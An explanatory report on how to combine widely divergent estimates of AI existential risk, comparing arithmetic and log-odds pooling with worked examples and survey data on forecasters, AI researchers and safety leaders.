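# Divergent AI Risk Estimates: Rival World Models or Evidence About One Quantity

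## Probabilities, odds and two ways to average them

Informed people's estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) range from near zero to near certainty. There are two standard ways to average such estimates into a single number, and when the estimates are this far apart, one can give an answer several times larger than the other. Which one to use depends on whether the estimates come from rival pictures of the world, only one of which is right, or are imprecise readings of the same quantity.

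Each estimate is a *credence*, the probability a person assigns to a claim given what they know. A credence about a one-off event is hard to check. When a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, anyone can collect the days that carried that forecast and count how many were wet. A credence about a catastrophe caused by AI this century can't be checked this way, because there are no earlier centuries with advanced AI to count. Two people can hold very different credences about it for decades without any event showing which of them was the better judge.

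*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a philosophical survey of ways to combine opinions, starts with a similar case, in which three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. A policymaker may need a summary of their views, somebody may want to score the group's collective record, or the group may have to act as one body and answer for what it does. A person who learns of the disagreement may also want to revise their own opinion. Most readers of AI risk estimates are in this last position. They have no detailed forecast of their own and see capable people disagree widely, but they still have to decide how worried to be.

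The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study that brought sceptical and concerned participants together. At the end of the study, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%, about 167 times as high. This large gap makes the two figures a good example for showing what each method of averaging does. Both are group medians, but for the arithmetic we can treat each as a single estimate.

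### Odds and log-odds

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. A probability of 0.12% gives odds of 0.0012 / 0.9988, which is about 0.0012014, or one to 832. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, as in 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. For rare events the odds and the probability are almost equal, but the gap grows as the probability rises. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 99% gives odds of 99.

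The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of zero, less likely events have negative log-odds, and more likely events have positive log-odds. For the running pair, the values are −6.724 (0.12%) and −1.386 (20%). The scale is unbounded in both directions and symmetrical around zero, so an 80% chance has log-odds of +1.386.

Converting probabilities to log-odds stretches the scale near zero. The steps from 0.12% to 1.2% and from 19% to 20% each add about one percentage point, but in log-odds the first is a distance of 2.31 and the second only 0.06. Estimates of 0.12% and 1.2% are therefore practically the same to somebody who thinks in percentage points, but far apart to somebody who thinks in log-odds.

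The scale has a use beyond this, which comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence when new information arrives. In log-odds the rule is a simple addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. Evidence that is three times as probable if the event will not happen subtracts ln 3, about 1.10, from a person's log-odds, whatever they were before. For this reason, Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes log-odds as units of the strength of evidence.

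### The arithmetic pool and the log-odds pool

A *pool* is a rule that takes several people's probabilities and returns one. The *arithmetic pool*, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is the ordinary weighted average:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The p's are the individual probabilities, and the w's are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, suggest that a weight could reflect a person's competence, so that better judges count for more. With equal weights, the three epidemiologists' probabilities pool to 50%. If the one who is 70% sure gets a weight of only one fifth because she does not work directly on polio, and the others get two fifths each, the pooled probability falls to 46%.

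The *log-odds pool* applies the same weighted average to the log-odds and then converts the result back. If q is the pooled probability,

ln(q / (1 − q)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

Averaging the logarithms of the odds is also called the logarithmic pool, the geometric pool or the geometric mean of odds. For a yes-or-no event, these are all the same calculation, because averaging the logarithms amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking a root.

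For the running pair with equal weights, the arithmetic pool takes one line: (0.12% + 20%) / 2 = 10.06%, or about 10.1%.

To pool the log-odds, we average −6.724 and −1.386 and get −4.055. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.01733, or roughly one to 58. Dividing 0.01733 by 1.01733 gives a probability of 1.70%.

A second method confirms this answer. The geometric mean of the two probabilities of catastrophe is the square root of 0.0012 × 0.20, or 1.55%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities of no catastrophe is the square root of 0.9988 × 0.80, or 89.39%. Together these make only 90.94%, so each must be divided by that total for them to add up to 100%. The probability of catastrophe is then 1.55 / 90.94, or 1.70%.

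With equal weights, the arithmetic pool of the two estimates is 10.1% and the log-odds pool is 1.7%, a difference of almost a factor of six. Changing the weights changes both figures but doesn't close the gap. If the sceptical estimate gets three quarters of the weight, the arithmetic pool is 5.1% and the log-odds pool is 0.45%, a factor of eleven.

Geometric pooling can give a different result when one outcome is split into several. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people who both give a 50% chance of no rain but divide the rest differently between light and heavy rain. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" returns 50% for a dry day, but pooling over all three outcomes returns slightly more. Arithmetic pooling gives the same answer either way. A log-odds pool of AI risk estimates for "existential catastrophe or not" can therefore differ from the total reached by pooling over extinction, civilisational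 collapse and neither, then adding the first two results. The calculations here all use the yes-or-no form.

### Why the gap depends on how far apart the estimates are

When estimates are close together, the choice of method hardly matters. For the epidemiologists, the log-odds pool is 49% and the arithmetic pool is 50%. The table compares the running pair with three others, all with equal weights. The pair 1% and 10% is an example in Alex Mennen's post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, and the pair 0.1% and 50% comes from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), a paper on learning how much weight to give each forecaster.

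| Estimates | Arithmetic pool | Log-odds pool | Arithmetic ÷ log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 15.0% | 14.3% | 1.05 |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25.1% | 3.1% | 8.2 |

To see where the pattern comes from, suppose both probabilities are small and the larger is r times the smaller. The arithmetic pool is then (1 + r) / 2 times the smaller estimate and the log-odds pool is about √r times it, so the arithmetic pool is about (1 + r) / (2√r) times the log-odds pool. That ratio is 1.06 when r is 2, about 1.7 when r is 10, about 5 when r is 100 and nearly 16 when r is 1,000. The ratio for the running pair is slightly below the formula's figure of 6.5 because 20% is not very small.

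The log-odds pool is also more sensitive to very small estimates. With two equally weighted estimates, the arithmetic pool can never fall below half of the larger one. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic pool would have moved only from 10.06% to 10.01%, while the log-odds pool would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.54%. At the limit, a single estimate of exactly zero makes the log-odds pool zero, provided that the estimate carries any weight and no other estimate is exactly 100%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "veto effect" for this. The arithmetic pool of zero and 20% is still 10%.

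Another way to see the gap is to ask what weights would make an arithmetic pool of the running pair come out at the log-odds figure. Let w be the weight on the 20% estimate. Then

20w + 0.12(1 − w) = 1.70

and w is about 0.08. An equal-weight log-odds pool of 0.12% and 20% therefore gives the same number as an arithmetic pool with 8% of the weight on the concerned estimate and 92% on the sceptical one.

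The 8% weight depends on these two estimates and changes when they do, so a person who averages log-odds need not think the concerned group has an 8% chance of being right. For estimates of 10% and 20%, the equivalent weight on the larger is 43%. For 0.012% and 20%, it is under 3%. The more extreme the sceptics' figure, the less arithmetic weight log-odds averaging effectively gives the other side, even though nobody has learned anything new about which side is more reliable. Whether that is a sensible response to an extreme estimate or a mistake depends on why the estimates differ.

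### Three readings of a spread

People can interpret a spread of estimates in three ways. They can treat the estimates as *rival hypotheses*, each based on a different world model (a connected set of assumptions about how AI and society work), only one of which is right. Someone who does not know which model is right weights each model's estimate by their credence in that model, which gives an arithmetic pool. They can also treat the estimates as *noisy readings* of one quantity, where every forecaster is trying to report the same underlying value and misses it by some error of their own. The aim is then to make the errors cancel, and forecasters who reason this way usually average in log-odds. Or they can treat the estimates as *independent evidence* about one event, where each forecaster knows something the others do not and, given whether the event happens, one forecaster's information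 is no help in predicting another's. The right operation is then to add up the evidence, which is not a form of averaging.

Independent evidence is easy to confuse with noisy readings, since both involve several people, one question and sums in log-odds. Mennen separates them with an example in which two experts start at 50% on some claim, collect evidence independently, and each come down to 25%. Any average of their estimates is 25%. But each expert has found evidence that favours the claim being false by three to one. Together, their findings favour it being false by nine to one, so a person who knows of both should be at 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. The final estimates are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on those estimates can tell the cases apart. To add the evidence, a listener has to know what the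 experts believed before they collected it and how much of it overlapped.

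## How far the estimates spread, and whether they form two groups

The 0.12% and 20% estimates used throughout this report are the medians of two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited because they disagreed with each other. They show how far apart two groups can be, but not how many people hold estimates near either figure or in between. We need broader samples to learn that, and four are useful.

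The oldest set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled its attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. A month later, Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a book talk at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

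| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | About 11 powers of ten, leaving out zeros |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | Mostly 0.1% to near certainty |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 5% | 0% to 100% |
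| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 5% to 95% |
| 89 Harvard audience members, before the talk | March 2026 | As for the researchers, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% band | 57% chose 40% or more |

The medians range from 0.38% to about 50%, partly because the questions differ. Extinction is a narrower outcome than extinction or disempowerment, and people disagree about what disempowerment means. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risk more broadly still, including a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Not every high estimate depends on a broad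 definition, however. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

The Harvard question is also conditional on companies going unimpeded. A person who thinks the risk is 50% in that case and 10% otherwise, and who sees a 40% chance of companies going unimpeded, has an overall estimate of 26% but would have ticked the 40–60% band.

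More recent surveys of researchers and experts do not replace the 2023 figures, because their questions are different. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. It was also a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and usually see the group's earlier answers, so it tends to narrow the spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy view that people can hold with very different probabilities in mind. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers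 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers "suggests not". This is hard to compare with a median of 5%, since someone who estimates 5% could reasonably call themselves concerned or unconcerned.

### The spread inside each group

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' highest probability for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. Half of them gave 0.38% or less, so on an ordinary percentage chart half the answers sit close together at the bottom and the superforecasters seem to agree. A logarithmic scale shows the differences among those low answers.

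The AI experts' estimates were higher and less scattered. Two of the 29 experts gave estimates far below the rest, and the others were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in a thousand to near certainty. The estimates from the 15 participants who specialised in existential risk in general were closer together, but still differed by a factor of 10 to 100.

A range depends entirely on its two most extreme estimates, so percentiles are a better guide to the spread. For the superforecasters and subject experts together, the 5th percentile for extinction caused by AI is about one in a million and the 95th is 37%, so the middle 90% of estimates spans a factor of roughly 390,000.

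These percentiles leave out seven people who answered exactly zero. Some of them may have meant that extinction is impossible, and others may have rounded a tiny number down. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so the choice of how to handle these answers matters a good deal. Plotting them at an arbitrary low value, such as one in a quadrillion, can create a separate peak far to the left of everybody else. The value chosen also affects averages. If one respondent in twenty says zero, replacing the zeros with one in a million instead of one in a quadrillion makes the odds from a log-odds pool 2.8 times as high.

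Whether superforecasters and AI experts disagree more about the near future or the distant one depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The median superforecaster gave 0.0001% for AI-caused extinction by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, while the median AI expert gave 0.02% and 1.1%. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the difference in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 1.1 to 2.6.

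The AI researchers' answers are lopsided in a similar way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of them run from 0% to 70%. The mean is 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority of high answers pulls it up. Since the 5th percentile is zero, at least about one researcher in twenty must have answered zero or something that rounds to it. A log-odds pool of the raw answers would break down here too.

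The wording of the question had less effect in this survey than one might expect. Each researcher received one of three versions. The first covered any AI-caused extinction or disempowerment, the second only the next 100 years, and the third only cases where humans fail to control advanced AI. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median was 5% or 10% for every version.

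Among the safety leaders, the mean was 34% and the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a second, smaller cluster at 50% or above. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. Of the four samples, this one has the clearest hint of two groups, but that hint appears in a chart drawn in percentage points.

### Counting peaks

A distribution is *bimodal* if it has two separate peaks. This sounds like something one could read straight off a chart, but the number of peaks depends on the scale. Suppose 100 forecasters give these answers:

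| Estimate | Forecasters | Forecasters per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 10 | 1,111 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 40 | 444 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 11 |
| 1% to 10% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 10% to 100% | 10 | 0.1 |

Each row covers one power of ten, so on a logarithmic scale the rows are equally wide and the middle column gives the height of the chart. It has two peaks, with heights of 40 and 30. On a percentage scale the rows have very different widths, and the right-hand column gives the height. That height only falls as the percentages rise, so there is one peak, at the low end. The second group is still there, but its 30 members are spread over nine percentage points, while the first group's 40 fall within less than a tenth of a percentage point.

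A percentage chart can also suggest two camps in a population that has none. If people's log-odds follow a single normal curve, centred on an even chance with a standard deviation of 2, about two thirds of them give estimates between 12% and 88%. Plotted in log-odds, the estimates have one peak, at 50%. Plotted in percentage points, they have two, near 2% and 98%, because the percentage scale squeezes estimates close together near 0% and 100%.

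This is a reason for caution about the safety leaders' second cluster. Based on the published quartiles, the middle half of the group has about 16 people per unit of log-odds, while the top quarter, from 50% to 95%, has about five. There could still be a small bump above 50%, but the quartiles are too coarse to show it. There are also only nine people at 70% or more, or about three per ten-point band, and chance alone could easily move any band's count by two.

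Even on a single agreed scale, two groups don't always produce two peaks. If the groups are the same size and each follows a normal curve with the same standard deviation, the combined distribution has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. This is because a normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards further out. When the centres are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint between them, so their sum peaks there. When the centres are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint and the sum dips. If one group is larger than the other, the centres have to be further apart still to produce two peaks.

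The two estimates in the running example, 0.12% and 20%, are 5.34 apart in log-odds. Two equal groups centred on them would show two peaks as long as the standard deviation within each group was below 2.67, a factor of about 14 in the odds. People within each group could therefore disagree with one another quite a lot before the two peaks merged.

The medians of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of about eight. For the two groups to form separate peaks, the standard deviation within each would have to be below a factor of 2.8. The AI experts' answers were spread roughly evenly over three powers of ten, which gives a standard deviation of about a factor of seven, and the superforecasters also differ by several powers of ten. Real answers don't follow normal curves exactly, but the rule suggests that the groups overlap too heavily for a combined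 chart to show a peak for each.

The lack of a dip is therefore weak evidence that everybody shares one world model. Two groups could reason from different assumptions and still produce a single broad hump if estimates within each group vary enough. Formal tests have the same limits. The dip test, a common one, measures how far the data are from the closest distribution with a single peak. Its result can change when the same people's probabilities are converted to log-odds, and with 29 or 59 answers it will detect only a large dip.

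### How recruitment makes and hides peaks

The gap in the running pair is real, but it doesn't show whether opinion as a whole is bimodal. The same gap could come from a large population whose estimates form a single normal hump in log-odds, centred on 1.7% with a standard deviation of 2.08. If a study invited only the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of that population, leaving out the middle 60%, the medians of the two groups would be 0.12% and 20%, the same figures as in the running pair.

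A study that recruits from both sides of a dispute will find two groups whether or not most people are somewhere in between, so this doesn't show that the real population is divided that way.

Recruitment can also hide a peak, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it, so few of them become AI safety leaders. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, 13 times the superforecasters' median. If a large group of informed people put the risk near 0.1%, this survey could not have found it. The survey can show how much safety leaders differ from one another, but it provides little evidence about how common their views are elsewhere.

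The Harvard audience was self-selected too, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was already about ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question. The survey would also have hidden any division among sceptics, because the lowest of its seven answer bands was "under 5%". Estimates of one in a million and 4% would have fallen in the same band, although they are further apart in log-odds than 4% and 99%.

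After about an hour of talk and discussion at the event, the median estimate moved up to the 60–80% band and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten experts are too few to prove much, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree. But at least for newcomers, an estimate may be a poor guide to which camp they will be in the next day.

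The 2023 researcher survey has the best protection against this kind of selection. Its organisers wrote to around 20,000 authors, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 15% responded, whereas AI Impacts puts the response rate of a 2025 survey of similar size by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4%. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results. The most useful check is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have answered out of concern about AI risk.

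That is good evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the median. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the distribution, which can change while the median barely moves. Suppose a tenth of all researchers hold estimates above 50% and are twice as likely as the others to respond. They would make up 18% of the answers, nearly double their true share. But the survey's median would be the figure that 55% of all researchers are at or below, which could easily be 5% as well. A cluster of high estimates could therefore partly reflect who replied.

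The tournament's two groups differed in more than expertise. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The difference in medians therefore shouldn't be attributed purely to knowing more about AI or being better at forecasting.

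Close agreement can also be misleading. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, and their answers clustered around 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. The models had probably been trained on much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts, so Kauk does not treat their answers as independent judgements. People who read the same books and go to the same meetings can also arrive at similar estimates, and counting each person separately would overstate the evidence from their agreement.

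For the same reason, a listener should not use the height of a peak as a camp weight, which is the credence they give to one camp's world model being right. The tournament had 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. If each person counts equally, the superforecasters get 75% of the weight, and the weighted average of the two medians is 1.0%. If the organisers had recruited equal numbers from each group and the medians had stayed the same, the average would have been 1.7%.

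## Estimates as rival hypotheses, one of which is right

The weight that a listener gives to a camp's world model is a credence like any other, so the ordinary rules of probability apply to it. Suppose that either the sceptical or the concerned world model is right, and let E stand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. E can then happen in two ways: the sceptical model is right and E happens anyway, or the concerned model is right and E happens. These two cases can't both occur, so their probabilities add:

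P(E) = P(sceptical model and E) + P(concerned model and E)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, this turns the sum into

P(E) = P(sceptical) × P(E | sceptical) + P(concerned) × P(E | concerned)

Each additional hypothesis adds a term of the same kind. This is the *law of total probability*, and it has the same form as the arithmetic pool. The weights are the listener's credences in the hypotheses, and the probabilities averaged are the risks the hypotheses imply. The result is a *mixture*, and a listener who accepts this set-up must average the risks this way.

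Suppose a fair coin selects which of two machines runs, and nobody sees how it lands. The first machine causes a disaster in 0.12% of its runs and the second in 20%. In 10,000 repetitions, each machine runs about 5,000 times, so we should expect 6 disasters from the first and 1,000 from the second, for a total of 1,006, or 10.06% of all runs. Someone who used the log-odds pool of 1.7% would expect only 170. An insurer who charged $1.70 to cover a $100 loss from the next run would pay out $10.06 on average.

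The derivation requires only that a listener who became certain of the concerned model would then put the risk at 20%. It doesn't require repeating this century 10,000 times, which nobody can do. AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, and the derivation works even if the world contains no "true" probability of 20%.

The derivation does need four premises:

- The hypotheses exclude one another.
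- Together, they cover all the possibilities.
- Each estimate is the probability of catastrophe that its hypothesis implies.
- The weights are the listener's own credences in the hypotheses, once they have heard the estimates.

The derivation does not require equal weights. It is just as valid for a listener who is 90% sure of the sceptical model, who gets a mixture of 2.1%.

### Who argues for it

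The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt generally prefers to average log-odds, but has pointed out that the arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. Cotton-Barratt regards this as a special case and thinks that, more often, every estimate provides some evidence about the answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the special case comes up often, particularly when people use a probability to decide what to do. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and a gamble is worth 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. One expert puts p at 10% and another at 0.1%, and Ord treats the real probability as equally likely to be either figure. The gamble is worth 50 on average if the first expert is right and 0.5 if the second is. The average of those two values is 25.25, so the gamble is the better choice. The arithmetic pool, 5.05%, gives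 the same value. The log-odds pool is about 1%, which would make the gamble worth about 5 and the certain option the better choice.

Now suppose the second expert says 0.0000001% and the prize rises to 500,000. There is still an even chance that the first expert is right, in which case the gamble is worth 50,000. But the log-odds pool falls so low that the gamble again seems to be worth only about 5. Ord finds this result crazy. The arithmetic pool matches the mixture here because the gamble's value is proportional to p. Some other things people care about, such as how many years an institution will last, are not proportional to p.

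One objection is that an estimate as extreme as 0.0000001% should get more weight, because a careful forecaster would never give one without overwhelming evidence. Ord replied that scientists often build a model, calculate a tiny probability and report it as their answer without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also replies that an extreme probability need not come from strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's probability for that sequence is more extreme, but the second expert must know something unusual about the coin. A low estimate of AI risk could likewise reflect detailed knowledge, or just a starting assumption that unprecedented events are very unlikely.

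Mennen's conditions are stricter than Ord's. They require that one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities using all the available information, that the others add nothing useful, and that the listener cannot tell which expert is the good one even after hearing every estimate. If the listener can get a clue from the estimates, for instance because one sounds ill-informed, the listener should change the weights before averaging but keep the same method of averaging.

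### Adding up the routes to catastrophe

Mennen has a second argument, which doesn't depend on one expert being right. Exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen, and three experts each favour a different one:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Arithmetic pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
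| Log-odds pool, each event separately | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

The log-odds pools don't add up to 100%, although one of the events is certain to happen. The log-odds pool for "A or B" as a single event is 67.5%, but the separate pools for A and B add up to 65%. The arithmetic pool doesn't have this problem, because averages add up correctly whenever each expert's probabilities do.

The discrepancy in this example is small, but it can be large for AI risk, because people who agree on the total may disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 20%. One assigns 19% to humans losing control of AI and 1% to deliberate misuse, and the other assigns 1% to loss of control and 19% to misuse. Any average of their total estimates is 20%. But pooling the log-odds for each route separately gives 4.6% per route, or 9.3% in total, which is less than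 half the risk that both forecasters accept. Arithmetic pooling gives 10% per route and 20% in total.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios, including war and misuse, plus a category for anything else. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for anything else, so the medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. If the scenarios excluded one another, a single researcher's answers should add up to 100%. The shortfall shows that medians, like log-odds pools, can add up to less than 100% when people disagree about the details. The survey warns that its scenarios may overlap, but overlap would push the total above 100%, so it does not explain the shortfall.

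Defenders of log-odds averaging usually argue that one can renormalise, scaling the geometric means for the full list of outcomes so that they add up to 100%. In Mennen's example, this gives the correct probability of one third for each event. One reader of Mennen's post argued that renormalising is a natural way to account for the fact that exactly one of the events must happen.

Mennen replies that the answer then depends on which questions somebody happened to ask. If the experts are asked only about A, its pooled probability is 32.5%. If they are also asked about B and C, it rises to 33.3%, although nobody has learned anything about A. The increase can't be a hidden form of evidence, because asking about B and C can only raise the figure for A, and a person who knows in advance which way their credence will move should already have moved it.

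The same thing happens with the two forecasters who agree on 20%. Renormalising over loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe gives a total risk of 9.8%, whereas the yes-or-no question gives 20%. If each forecaster had assigned 19.99% to their favoured route and 0.01% to the other, the total would be 1.1%.

The direction of the change follows a general rule. Suppose an outcome splits into several parts, and two forecasters give the parts probabilities a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

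√(a₁b₁) + √(a₂b₂) + … ≤ √((a₁ + a₂ + …)(b₁ + b₂ + …))

The two sides are equal only when both forecasters divide the outcome in the same proportions. Otherwise, splitting an outcome lowers its pooled probability and raises the probability of everything else. Listing several routes to catastrophe in a survey therefore lowers the log-odds pool of the total risk, and listing several ways to survive raises it.

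Suppose the sceptic divides survival into an 89.88% chance that AI progress stalls and a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives safely, while the concerned forecaster gives these outcomes 10% and 70%. Their estimates of catastrophe are still 0.12% and 20%, but pooling over these three outcomes instead of two raises the combined estimate from 1.7% to 2.7%.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* defends log-odds pooling and attributes the problem to a different step, merging B and C into "not A". How strongly evidence supports or counts against a merged outcome depends on what that outcome contains. Suppose a coin may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, the last two are merged into "not fair", and the coin lands heads. This is evidence against a fair coin for somebody whose only alternative was a two-headed one, but it proves the coin is fair for somebody whose only alternative was a two-tailed one.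 The post's main advice is to be very careful when merging outcomes.

This explains the source of the inconsistency, but the forecaster still needs the right list of outcomes, and the post says it has no general way of finding one. As Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling*, a geometric pool exists only relative to a chosen list. Unlike dice or coin flips, AI catastrophes have no obvious list, since one could divide loss of control by mechanism, decade or country. Each division that forecasters disagree about would lower the pooled risk further.

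Dietrich and List describe a theorem that turns this complaint into an argument for the arithmetic pool. It requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities people give that event, and that the pool match people's opinions when they all agree exactly. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only weighted arithmetic averages meet both requirements. With such an average, an organiser can't change the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail.

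The requirement to look at one event at a time is disputable. Dietrich and List see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately. They also note that arithmetic pooling can make events dependent even when every individual considers them independent. Suppose the chance of a serious accident at each of two AI projects is 1% under one model and 50% under another, and the accidents are independent under both. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 25.5% for an accident at each project and 12.5% for accidents at both, nearly twice the 6.5% expected if they were independent.

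If the estimates come from rival hypotheses, however, that connection is correct. An accident at the first project would make the more pessimistic model much more credible, which would increase its weight in the mixture and raise the probability of a second accident. *My way or her way* describes a conflict in which weighted pooling has to be arithmetic to produce proper probabilities but geometric to respect Bayes' rule. That conflict arises only if the weights stay fixed when evidence comes in, so it doesn't arise here.

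The additivity argument reveals no inconsistency when only one yes-or-no question is asked, because the log-odds pools of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" always add up to 100%. It shows that log-odds averaging is unreliable across a set of related questions, but not that 1.7% is the wrong answer to one of them. Showing that requires the premise that one of the hypotheses is right. Mennen originally called log-odds averaging "senseless" but later withdrew the word because the method seems to perform well in practice, while still objecting to its theoretical properties.

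### The lottery and the lone high estimate

One reader answered Mennen with a counterexample in which ten people estimate the chance of winning a lottery with randomly chosen numbers. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. Averaging the log-odds gives about one in 20 million, which is five times too high but far more sensible.

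A reply to the counterexample applies the same numbers to a different question. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them calculate from the sequence's length how rarely it would turn up by chance and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 and says one in ten. Here the tenth estimate is the one to trust, and the log-odds pool of one in 20 million would be badly wrong.

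No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right, because the tenth person deserves a different weight in each. Anyone who knows how lotteries work should give practically no credence to the one-in-ten estimate. If that estimate gets a weight of one in a billion, the arithmetic pool is 1.01 in 100 million, which is fine. The lottery example is therefore an objection to equal weights, which the law of total probability does not require.

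We can calculate a lottery's odds from its rules and look up a genetic sequence, but we can't do either for AI risk, which one camp puts at 0.12% and the other at 20%. So a listener has no comparable grounds for giving either camp a weight close to zero.

One high estimate sets a floor under the arithmetic pool, equal to the estimate multiplied by its weight. If one of ten equally weighted forecasters says 20%, the result can't be below 2%, even if the other nine say one in a trillion. A related complaint is that this gives a single alarmist too much power, but anyone who gives 10% credence to a model that implies a 20% risk is committed to an overall risk of at least 2%. To reach an overall figure of 0.5% from the running pair, a listener needs good reasons, which they may have, for putting the concerned model's chance of being right at about 1.9%.

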